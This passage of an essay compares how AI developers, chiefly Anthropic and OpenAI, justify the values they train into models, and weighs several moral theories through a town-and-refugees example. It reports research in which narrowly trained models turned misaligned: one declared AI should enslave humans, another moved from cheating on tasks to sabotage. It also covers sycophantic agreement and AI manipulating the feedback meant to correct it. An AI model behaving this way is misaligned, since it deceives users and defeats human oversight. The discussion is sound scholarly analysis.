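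Nobody can check which condition holds, so Claude needs other guidance for everyday decisions. Anthropic cares more about ethical practice than theory. It wants Claude to act in ways that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as sensible, and to treat moral intuitions as data even when they are hard to justify systematically.

### When Claude may appeal to feeling

Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". Claude may not bribe anyone into a belief, exploit psychological weaknesses, or create a false impression by selective emphasis. Under these rules, Claude could tell the townsman about the baker if her story were true and fairly typical of the camp. It couldn't tell him the invented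 story about the herders, or tell the true story of the robber as though all refugees were like him.

Anthropic defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Like many definitions of manipulation, this one depends mostly on what counts as "illegitimate". As a practical test, Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling the person how it is trying to influence her, or expects her to be upset when she finds out. Rorty could have used nearly the same test to separate convincing people from talking them round. The test has the same weakness in both uses, since someone whose views have been shaped thoroughly enough may not be upset.

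Some of Anthropic's rules for Claude exist because Claude talks with far more people at once than a human speaker can. If it nudged them all towards its own views, it could make a whole society's opinions more alike. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to be wary of promoting its views, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and by default to keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself. These rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. Claude isn't lying when it writes a one-sided essay at a user's request, and the rules about harm cover what the user might do with the essay.

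### Holding a value against an argument

Anthropic lists seven things that Claude should never do, whatever anyone tells it. They include giving serious help to people who want to make weapons capable of mass casualties, helping a group seize illegitimate and unprecedented control over society, and clearly and substantially undermining Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct its models. Claude should refuse even when it can't rebut an argument for doing one of them. Anthropic writes that "the strength of an argument is not sufficient justification" and that a persuasive case for doing one of these things should make Claude more suspicious that something is wrong.

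This seems at odds with a document that relies so heavily on reasons. Anthropic's main answer is that the possible harms are so severe and irreversible that it is better for Claude to be wrong in a few unusual cases than to risk being talked into a catastrophe. Claude is also badly placed to judge such arguments. It often can't check what people tell it, take time to think or consult anyone, and some people try to deceive it. A series of plausible steps can lead to a terrible conclusion even when nobody is lying.

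Suppose a thousand people each give Claude an argument for helping them make a nerve agent. Claude can't find a fault in any of the arguments, but only one of the people should get help. A model that acts on every argument it can't refute will wrongly help 999 people, while one that always refuses will wrongly turn away one. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds wherever bad arguments of this kind greatly outnumber good ones and the model can't tell them apart.

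Anthropic's argument for resisting arguments is consistent because it concerns the policy, not the single case. Similarly, a bank can have excellent reasons to forbid its clerks to open the vault for anyone who telephones, however good the caller's story. Claude may admit that an argument is interesting and that it has no reply, as long as it does not act on the argument.

A planter could have used this reasoning to dismiss abolitionist pamphlets, saying that a persuasive case for ruining his colony should make him suspicious. The best reply is probably that Anthropic's constraints only forbid Claude to do certain things, so it can satisfy all of them at once by refusing to act, while the planter had to keep people enslaved. Anthropic also limits the constraints to flagrant cases and defends them partly by arguing that the harms they guard against conflict with widely accepted values. The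 planter would have found it harder to argue that abolition conflicted with such values, since hundreds of thousands of his countrymen had petitioned against the slave trade.

Oversight is harder to justify, because Anthropic accepts that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else's attack with a biological weapon, so people could die because Claude refused to act. Anthropic's argument is a kind of wager: Claude should accept correction because nobody can yet verify whether its values are good. If they are good, little is lost, because good values and correction will rarely conflict disastrously. If they are bad in some way that nobody has noticed, correction may avert a disaster.

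Whether Anthropic's wager on human oversight is a good one depends on who does the correcting. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI that always submitted would be only as good as the people in charge of it. It therefore lets Claude refuse to join projects it finds morally abhorrent, provided that it doesn't lie, sabotage work or escape control. Claude also has no duty to support oversight by anyone who has stolen the model or bypassed the company's official processes. But because those processes are Anthropic's own, someone who distrusts the company will see a greater downside to the wager than Anthropic does.

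Anthropic also writes that it doesn't want Claude's safety to depend on whether Claude accepts this reasoning. So although the company welcomes Claude's agreement, training is meant to maintain these commitments without it. Anthropic admits there is "something uncomfortable" about asking Claude to act in ways its ethics might ultimately reject.

### OpenAI's appeal to freedom and disagreement

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's fuller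 explanation from March probably still represents its thinking.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that settles which instructions a model should follow when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. Developers and users can't override a few hard rules, but most of the rest are defaults they can change. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. If it trained them to obey or disobey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers to leave people their autonomy and intellectual freedom.

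OpenAI also explains why an intelligent model couldn't work out the right behaviour from an instruction to be helpful and safe. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but models often face questions with no single moral answer that everyone can agree on, and intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. Yudkowsky gave AI designers a similar warning. OpenAI's claim is about agreement, not truth, so a moral realist can accept it and still hold that one of the disputed answers may be correct.

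OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates what leaving people their freedom means with a user who asks for a business plan for a new tobacco company. The model should supply the plan, and it breaks the Spec if it insists on discussing the ethics of selling tobacco first. This rule is defensible, since the business is legal and the user didn't ask for moral advice, but it rests on OpenAI's moral judgement that the user's freedom to pursue a legal business counts for more here than the interests of the people who will smoke the product. OpenAI acknowledges the general point when it calls decisions about what is helpful and safe inherently value-laden.

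OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) appeals to values other than freedom, calling human safety and human rights paramount to the company's mission. An advantage of appealing to human rights, as Maritain noticed, is that people can accept them for different reasons. The disadvantage, which Gardner noticed, is that a general principle settles little, as the tobacco case shows.

OpenAI's approach to persuasion relies mostly on objectivity. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, encourages thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, provided the model doesn't promote an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that under the October 2026 revision,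 users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular slant, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI's value of human agency also supports this approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Objectivity protects a user from flattery she didn't ask for, but it is less helpful on moral questions than on factual ones. A model can report fairly what people think about refugees. But choosing which views are worth reporting, and whether to call new arrivals refugees or migrants, requires standards that some of the people holding those views would dispute.

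### Who gets a say

OpenAI publishes the Spec so that anyone can criticise it, and says that it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. In 2025, for example, it surveyed about a thousand people around the world, compared their views with the Spec, and adopted some of the resulting suggestions. Any employee can propose a change, and a group from various departments approves the final text.

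Anthropic consulted outsiders too. Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness* describes months of talks with religious scholars and philosophers. In the constitution's acknowledgements, Anthropic thanks a Catholic priest, a bishop, and several Claude models that commented on drafts.

In both cases outsiders advise and the company decides. Habermas's principle is much more demanding because it requires the agreement of everyone affected. A company can fairly answer that it can't hold a discussion with hundreds of millions of people before it releases a model. Publishing its reasons at least gives them something specific to object to. But the company can ask people what they think without having to satisfy them, and if it selects which objections to act on, its position is rather like the town council's.

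### What giving a model reasons does

When Anthropic trains Claude on reasons for its values, it could be justifying those values to Claude, persuading Claude to accept them, or conditioning Claude to hold them. Conditioning changes behaviour by reward or repetition, whether or not the learner sees any reason for the change. Training fits this description when it only makes highly ranked replies more likely. Unlike a person who can hear an argument and walk away unconvinced, Claude can't decline to have its weights adjusted, and if it still rejects part of what it was taught, Anthropic can train it again.

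Conditioning can produce an ability to reason. Children learn their multiplication tables largely by drill and can later use them to find a mistake in their teacher's arithmetic. A model that has learned why a rule exists may be able to work out what to do where the rule doesn't fit. Whether teaching a model these reasons amounts to persuading it depends on whether a language model can accept a claim at all, which philosophers dispute.

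Nothing that happens inside Claude can show whether its values are justified. A company with a bad document could train its model to endorse it, just as the town's school taught its pupils to approve of their own schooling. Claude's agreement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic chose well. Disagreement would be more informative because it would have survived training that pushed the other way, though it might also result from faulty training. Anthropic asks current Claude models for their views on the document and writes that it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after genuine reflection. This policy is sensible only if the company treats disagreement as a possible sign that the document is wrong, and not just as a fault to train away.

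Anthropic claims that explaining rules makes them generalise better, but the constitution contains no measurements to support this. Experiments from 2025 do show that the context given for a behaviour can change what a model learns from it. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humans. When the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, the training had no such effect.

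Later that year, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result with a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Cheating led to other misbehaviour, including sabotage. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

Both results fit Anthropic's view that a model learns something about its own character from narrow training. But neither experiment compared a rule alone with the same rule plus reasons, or showed that a reason has to be good to have this effect. A direct test would train one copy of a model on rules alone, another on the rules with good reasons, and a third on the rules with bad reasons of the same length, then test all three copies on cases the rules don't cover. If the bad reasons worked as well as the good ones, explaining rules would be a useful training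 technique, but its success wouldn't depend on the quality of the explanation.

OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision and is exploring new training methods to help them internalise the principles.

### Objections from outside

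The international lawyer Yuval Shany objects to how Anthropic addresses its reasons. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution primarily for Claude and that some topics may interest human readers less. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany calls this assumption "neither obvious nor explained" and argues that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a more suitable version for them. He has a good point, because the people Claude advises might hold Anthropic to account, which Claude can't do.

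Published reasons, however good, justify only the values of the models they cover. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* warns that a company could publish an admirable document for its public chatbot while a more powerful internal model, used for research or lobbying, follows instructions to put the company's interests first. The reader doesn't allege that OpenAI does this, but asks it to be open about the values of its internal models too. Anthropic limits its constitution to its general-access models and mentions that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

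Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have answers that several considerations already favour, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. OpenAI had set a higher standard in March, when it wrote that the Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them". Almost everyone may agree with an easy example, but it doesn't show which value OpenAI would sacrifice when two conflict, and that choice most needs justifying.

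## What would each view require of the values given to an AI system?

Suppose a developer writes into its constitution or model specification that an AI system should count everyone affected by a request, whatever group they belong to. This value has consequences as soon as interests conflict, even though it sounds like one of the easy examples Mowshowitz complained about. If the town clerk asks an AI system to draft winter rules for the hall, a system trained on this value should point out how the rules would affect the refugees, even if the clerk mentioned only the choir and the harvest dance. The value rules out ignoring the refugees because they are outsiders, but it doesn't settle how much weight they should get.

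The council may well ask why its drafting software keeps bringing up the camp. The developer's answer will depend on what it thinks could justify a value, and to whom.

### Grounds that hold for everyone

A Kantian developer would look for an argument that the council can't reject without contradicting itself. If Gewirth's argument worked, it would apply to every agent, perhaps including the AI system. A vote against the value wouldn't count against the argument, but anyone could refute it by pointing out a mistake in the reasoning. Since the step from needing something to having a right to it looks unproven, the developer couldn't honestly tell the council the matter is settled. The developer would need a further argument to cover babies, who have interests but don't yet act for purposes in Gewirth's sense.

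Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, offer a shorter argument for five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that if people valued the opposite of any of these, humanity would die out and nobody would be left to value anything, so valuing extinction means "absurdly valuing not valuing". They want developers to derive more specific principles from the five values, so that a "harmless" model is one that doesn't threaten those values.

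The argument doesn't show a contradiction. Someone who thinks life contains more misery than joy might want all valuing to end, and this is no more contradictory than wanting to fall asleep. The argument also gives little support to the view that everyone counts. Hou and Green say their values apply to groups, not individuals, and humanity has survived for thousands of years while towns shut strangers out.

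A moral realist would say that the refugees' interests matter whatever the council thinks. Some people hope that moral truth would also make AI safer, because a sufficiently intelligent system would discover it. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) calls this "natural alignment" and thinks it is possible, but not if developers rely on forced control, because an autonomous agent won't willingly preserve norms that people use to suppress its autonomy.

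Natural alignment faces difficulties even without forced control. A system might discover what is right and not care, as Yudkowsky warned. It might also discover that its makers were wrong, for instance because people owe their neighbours far more than this value suggests. A realist developer should then revise the document, but would first need to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction, so moral truth would help with alignment only as far as people could recognise it.

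### Extrapolating what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an early alternative to writing moral principles into a machine in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. A powerful AI would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they hope to be. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and find the desires that converge. If the townsman wants the hall shut because he thinks the refugees are soldiers in disguise, the AI would work out what he would want without that mistake.

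This ground appeals to what people would accept after a great deal of reflection, not to what any actual audience accepts. It still depends on what human beings are like, so it isn't universal in Kant's sense. The value would be justified if people's wishes converged on it after that reflection, but not if they converged on something else.

The obvious risk is that people wouldn't converge on anything, even if they were wiser. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this as a main problem, along with the extreme difficulty of writing a program to work out what wiser people would want. Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost at once, and added a note to its introduction saying that the insight he expected to overtake it had arrived within two days. Developers can now build models that predict which statements people will endorse, and can check the predictions by asking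 them, but they can't check predictions about what people would endorse if they were wiser in the same way.

The proposal is also circular as a defence of this particular value. A designer who extrapolates the wishes of humanity as a whole has already decided to count everyone, whatever group they belong to. If the council ran the same procedure on the townspeople alone, it might get a narrower answer. If the townspeople's wiser wishes still included the refugees, that would be a much better argument for the value, because the procedure would not have counted the refugees from the start.

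### The Habermas Machine

Habermas wanted people to test norms in real discussions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used language models to help real groups agree. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and they named their system the Habermas Machine. They tested it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round took about 15 minutes:

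1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best candidates.
3. The participants ranked the selected statements and privately criticised the winner.
4. The system used their criticisms to write new statements. The participants ranked these too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

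In one experiment, which had no criticism stage, the researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. They picked a member of each group at random, trained her to write group statements and promised her a bonus whenever the group preferred hers. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

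Participants also preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. In another test, groups ranked revisions more highly when the system had received their criticisms than when it hadn't. Group members tended to agree more with each other afterwards, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions. The main results held in a virtual citizens' assembly demographically representative of the UK.

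A developer could use this method to find out whether people would endorse counting everyone affected. In some ways it would come closer to Habermas's conditions than a town meeting does, because everyone gets the same time to write and nobody can shout anyone down. But a group's endorsement wouldn't show that the value meets his standard, for three reasons.

The participants never have to answer each other. A refugee might write that her son sleeps in mud, and a townsman might see only a statement that the town should consider everyone's needs. He could endorse that statement without considering the reason she gave. People can also approve a vague statement when they would reject a more precise one.

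The system also chooses its words by predicting what people will approve, which looks more like strategic action than like offering reasons. The researchers told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements, so they weren't deceiving anyone, but a statement can win approval without having the best reasons behind it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that consensus is instead a precondition of the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation. If he is right, designing a system to maximise agreement turns one of Habermas's assumptions about argument into a goal.

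Finally, the participants may not include everyone affected. Five townspeople could unanimously endorse a statement that leaves the refugees out. Habermas's principle would require the refugees' agreement too, which the machine can't obtain unless someone invites them to take part.

Later work has focused on involving more people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) asks whether AI could ease the trade-off between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and equality described by the political scientist James Fishkin. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI has made the mediator faster but hasn't saved participants any effort, since they must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. A refugee who works all day could then have a say, but her representative could concede a point without convincing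 her of it. To meet Habermas's standard, she would have to hear the reasons and be free to withdraw the concession.

*Habermolt* also describes Pol.is, a platform that instead shows where people disagree by grouping them according to how they vote on one another's statements. This may be more useful to a developer who wants to find objections to a value before training a model on it.

### Fair principles without a true theory

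In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is not to find the true moral theory. He thinks it very unlikely that any current theory captures the whole truth. Even if someone discovered the truth, she probably couldn't persuade everyone by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building her theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on everyone else, which could lead to domination.

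Gabriel also rejects the idea that AI can become ethical just by learning from people's choices, since people may choose badly. He proposes looking for a fair way to select principles, and considers three. Developers could use principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Or they could combine people's actual views by a fair rule, as the Habermas Machine does with rankings.

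The veil of ignorance gives a simple argument for counting everyone. A woman who doesn't know whether she will be the clerk, a member of the choir or a refugee has a strong reason to want the refugees counted. But the council can ask why refugees belong behind the veil. Gabriel answers that people are free and equal, which is very close to the value the argument was supposed to defend.

Human rights have wide support, but Gabriel notes that people agree more about rights not to suffer harm than about rights to receive help, and the refugees' claim to shelter is of the second kind. Agreement among existing codes of AI ethics isn't much help either. He cites a 2019 review of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed on what the principles meant and whom they concerned, and few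 came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. A code that endorses fairness helps the refugees only if someone decides that it covers them.

Gabriel doesn't treat agreement as sufficient. He would allow constraints on technology to prevent oppressive practices, even where most people in a society support those practices. This is sensible, but something besides agreement has to justify the constraints. His objection to domination is a moral view, and a town that sees nothing wrong with imposing its values on others may not see why it needs a fair procedure.

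In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling criticise two popular targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved and have the wrong kind of justification. According to a University of Oxford notice for a talk by Gabriel, also titled *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), they hold that AI should follow principles produced by fair processes, and that this satisfies the demand for public justification. They also think this approach reveals underappreciated ways for AI to be misaligned. For example, the clerk's software might do exactly what he intended and still be misaligned because it ignored the refugees' claim. On this view, the developer shouldn't revise the value on its own authority, since the people who have to live with the value are entitled to a fair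 say in it.

### Letting cases correct the principles

A value chosen by a fair vote can still give absurd answers in particular cases. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, therefore proposes that developers use wide reflective equilibrium to revise their principles. He thinks training on a constitution already resembles this method, but it usually corrects the model's replies to fit the principles without revising the principles in response to bad replies. Anthropic has since replaced its constitution, so principles do change between versions, but Brophy's proposal would make such changes a regular part of the process.

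Applied to counting everyone, the method might go like this:

1. A user asks for help haggling over a used car. A model that gave the seller's interests the same weight as hers might refuse to get her a good price. Most people would think this silly.
2. The developer revises the value. The model may help users pursue their own interests honestly, but mustn't ignore serious harm to anyone else.
3. The revised value lets the clerk reserve the hall for the choir on Sundays. It still requires the model to mention that families in the camp may freeze.
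4. A tester judges that the model should leave out the camp because its people are foreigners. Psychological research on how people favour their own group gives the developer a reason to distrust this judgement, so it keeps the value.

The resulting value is better than the one the developer started with, and people can inspect the reasons for it. But a developer who trusted the tester's judgement more than the psychology could reach a different equilibrium. Brophy replies that people can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. That may rule out some equilibria, but "count every citizen" is about as simple as "count everyone", and preferring the wider principle for its scope comes close to assuming that outsiders matter.

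*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that language models could help people with this work by comparing principles, inventing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgements. A model might have produced the used-car example before any user did. People would still have to decide whether the example showed that the value should change or only that the seller should be more generous.

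### The quilt

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that much work on alignment assumes what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence. According to this axiom, rational agents would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs and values if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion. The paper's main example is coherent extrapolated volition. It also mentions reflective equilibrium, though this seems unfair to Rawls, who left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium.

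They compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They drop it partly because many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. This evidence doesn't show what would happen under ideal conditions, but developers have to release models under actual ones, so it is reasonable to plan for lasting disagreement.

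They take their alternative from Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt, and contrasted this with getting "a clearer vision of something true and deep". Communities are the patches, and conventions, courts and habits of compromise are the stitches. Leibo and his colleagues propose four design principles:

- **Contextual grounding.** A system should know enough about its setting to act appropriately. The clerk's software should know that it works for a town council and that there is a camp outside the town.
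- **Community customization.** Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- **Continual adaptation.** A system should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what counts as appropriate.

On this approach, the developer would defend counting everyone by showing that it helps people live together. It might tell the council that rules which ignore a thousand cold and hungry people next door are likely to end in a riot. If the value caused more conflict than it prevented, that would count against it. But the council is free to customise the software and could tell it to count only townspeople. The refugees need the value most but have the least power to keep it unless regulators step in, because they aren't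 users or voters and their disapproval may never reach the system.

Leibo and colleagues want to replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?" because, they say, the first presupposes a single coherent set of values. But the second also presupposes that some particular people are the "we" and that living together is worth the trouble, which a council with strong walls might dispute.

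They don't discuss this objection, but they do answer the charge of relativism. They say that a quilt needs sound stitching whatever its pattern, and that people can study rigorously which methods of managing conflict work. They add that norms such as the condemnation of war crimes are pragmatically defended principles that protect pluralism, not timeless truths. This shows that some arrangements keep the peace better than others, but not that peace matters more than whatever the council hopes to gain by keeping the refugees out, or that the peace must be fair. They list coercion and inertia among the things that can hold a society together.

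Their best answer would be to admit that they start from a value and point out that everyone else does too. Rorty said much the same about his defence of liberalism. They can easily admit this about peace, since most people want to avoid violent conflict. It is harder to admit about "we", because the council disputes whether outsiders belong to it. Rorty's method for enlarging the "we" was sentimental education, so software that followed his 1993 lecture would tell the clerk about the baker. The four principles don't include sentimental education.

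### Ratings as attitudes

In a companion paper, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), three of the same researchers and a colleague describe "morality talk" as a form of social sanctioning that people use to claim that a norm is exceptionally important and applies very widely. Stevenson similarly explained moral language by what people do to each other with it.

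Stevenson's theory also fits a common training method, in which people compare a model's replies and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference data record what people rank higher but fail to record why. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on speech to protect dignity. The data contain only their opposite rankings, so a disagreement that the groups could argue about looks like a difference in taste.

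Edelman and his colleagues consider this a defect of the data. An emotivist could reply that it is roughly what moral disagreement is like, and that training passes the raters' attitudes on to the model. None of these researchers argues for that view, so what follows is an extension of Stevenson's theory. It would leave the developer with several ways to justify counting everyone:

- It can check the raters' facts. If some of them approved of ignoring the camp because they thought it was full of soldiers, it can correct them and ask again.
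- It can check their consistency, for example by asking whether they would approve of a neighbouring town's software ignoring *them*.
- It can say which considerations should move people. On Stevenson's later view this is a further moral judgement, so the developer would have to take responsibility for it and couldn't attribute it to the raters.

It can't show a well-informed and consistent council that the council is mistaken. Rankings alone don't even support the checks on facts, because a rater who disliked a refugee's accent may have given the same score as one who worried about the roof. An emotivist developer therefore has as much reason as Habermas to collect people's reasons along with their ratings. She can also agree with Neuman that a system trained for raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice", because if she called the result just, she would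 be expressing her own approval rather than theirs.

### The answers compared

| View | What would defend the value | To whom | What would count against it | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian argument | A proof that every agent is committed to it | Every rational agent | A step that doesn't follow | Anyone who finds a mistake |
| Moral realism | Evidence that outsiders' interests matter whatever people think | Anyone who can weigh the evidence | Better evidence, including disagreement among informed people | Whoever has the better evidence |
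| Coherent extrapolated volition | Convergence of wiser people's wishes on it | Humanity after reflection | No convergence, or convergence on something else | Nobody directly, since the value follows the predicted wishes |
| Habermas | Free acceptance of its consequences | Everyone affected, including the refugees | A good objection that nobody can answer | Everyone affected, by discussion |
| Gabriel's fair principles | Selection by a fair process | People with different reasonable beliefs | An unfair process, or agreement only on words | The public, through a fair process |
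| Wide reflective equilibrium | Fit with considered judgements and background theories | People who share enough of those judgements | A firm judgement or well-supported theory that conflicts with it | Whoever does the reasoning, with critics' help |
| Rorty, and Leibo and colleagues | Less cruelty or less conflict | The people who have to live together | A practice that works better | Each community, within wider limits |
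| Emotivism | Facts that lead people to approve of it | People whom those facts can move | False beliefs or inconsistent attitudes behind the approval | Anyone who can change the attitudes |

### When AI helps to produce the agreement

Several of these views count people's agreement in a value's favour. But a system trained on that value may spend years talking to the people whose agreement is counted. Suppose the whole town uses the same software for letters, schoolwork and advice, and after five years a survey finds that nine in ten people approve of counting everyone. The developer cites this as evidence that it chose well. A single conversation with a chatbot can change people's opinions, and although most of that effect fades, daily use might keep renewing it. The survey could therefore reflect the software's influence as much as the value's merits.

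AI can also make people appear to agree without changing anyone's mind. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. The townsman hears that a town should look after its own, the baker hears that everyone counts, and both say in the survey that the software shares their values. Vishwarupe and his colleagues want models to make disagreement visible, and to change position when a user offers a new reason but not when he merely insists. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to follow users' opinions and scored low on this kind of principled revision. The paper acknowledges that someone has to decide what counts as "principled", and that this decision is open to dispute.

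Neuman describes a milder version, "alignment-induced consensus", in which a model produces calm, inclusive compromises that hide real divisions. A developer who reads only those compromises might conclude that the public has no serious objections to its values.

Influence alone doesn't discredit an agreement. If the software truthfully tells the clerk that there are two hundred children in the camp and he changes his mind, he has learned something. The difficulty is distinguishing this from agreement that the software would have produced whether or not the value deserved to be agreed with.

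Kantians and realists are in the best position in principle, because they don't think agreement is what justifies a value. For them, a mistake in Gewirth's argument would remain a mistake even if everyone stopped noticing it. But they still rely on human judgement to check proofs and weigh evidence, and if AI has shaped that judgement, they may be unable to detect an error. Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar advantage, because it ignores what people currently endorse. However, the same AI might both influence people and predict what they would want if they were wiser, and then nobody would be in a position to contradict it.

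Habermas can say that an agreement doesn't count if strategic influence produced it. To guard against this, the developer can publish how it trains the system to influence people, let those affected question that training, and hold some discussions without the system. Tessler and colleagues compared groups mediated by an AI with people who exchanged views directly, and concluded that bias in the AI didn't explain how opinions changed. That is reassuring for sessions of about an hour, but nobody has a comparison group for a society that has used AI for years.

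Rawls and Gabriel can argue that agreement between people of different creeds adds little support for a value if the same model persuaded them all, because they didn't reach it independently. Since Rawls argued for a principle before considering whether the public would accept it, the developer would also need a case for the value that doesn't rely on the survey. Gabriel could add that a process isn't fair if one party trains the adviser that everyone else consults.

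Someone using wide reflective equilibrium can treat the software's influence as one more background fact. If she learns that it has been nudging her towards a judgement, she should trust that judgement less, just as she would if she had a financial interest in it. Written records would help her compare what people thought before they used the software with what they think now, and she could ask them to explain the change.

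Rorty's test is whether people would still agree if they knew how the software had influenced them. It would expose a secret campaign but miss an influence they had come to approve of. He would also rely on a free press and on contact with many sorts of people, which help less if those people have all consulted the same model. Leibo and his colleagues consider AI that becomes powerful enough to manipulate the feedback meant to correct it. They propose decentralised feedback that becomes stronger under such attempts, but they don't explain how to build it. They also allow many local systems to start from one general model, in which case those systems could share the same bias.

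An emotivist can condemn the manipulation and correct any false beliefs it relied on. But if the software has changed people's attitudes without deceiving them, she can only say that she disapproves, and the software may have persuaded her neighbours not to disapprove.

People who hold any of these views could also ask a developer to run an experiment. The developer could randomly assign volunteers to use its ordinary model, a model trained on the opposite value, or no model, and then ask them all whether outsiders should count. If each model persuaded most of its users of the value it was given, their agreement would be very weak evidence of which value was right, since a skilful teacher can persuade a class of something false. The result wouldn't show that counting everyone was wrong, but the developer would have to defend that value by other means. It could begin by asking the people in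 the camp, if they have never used the software.
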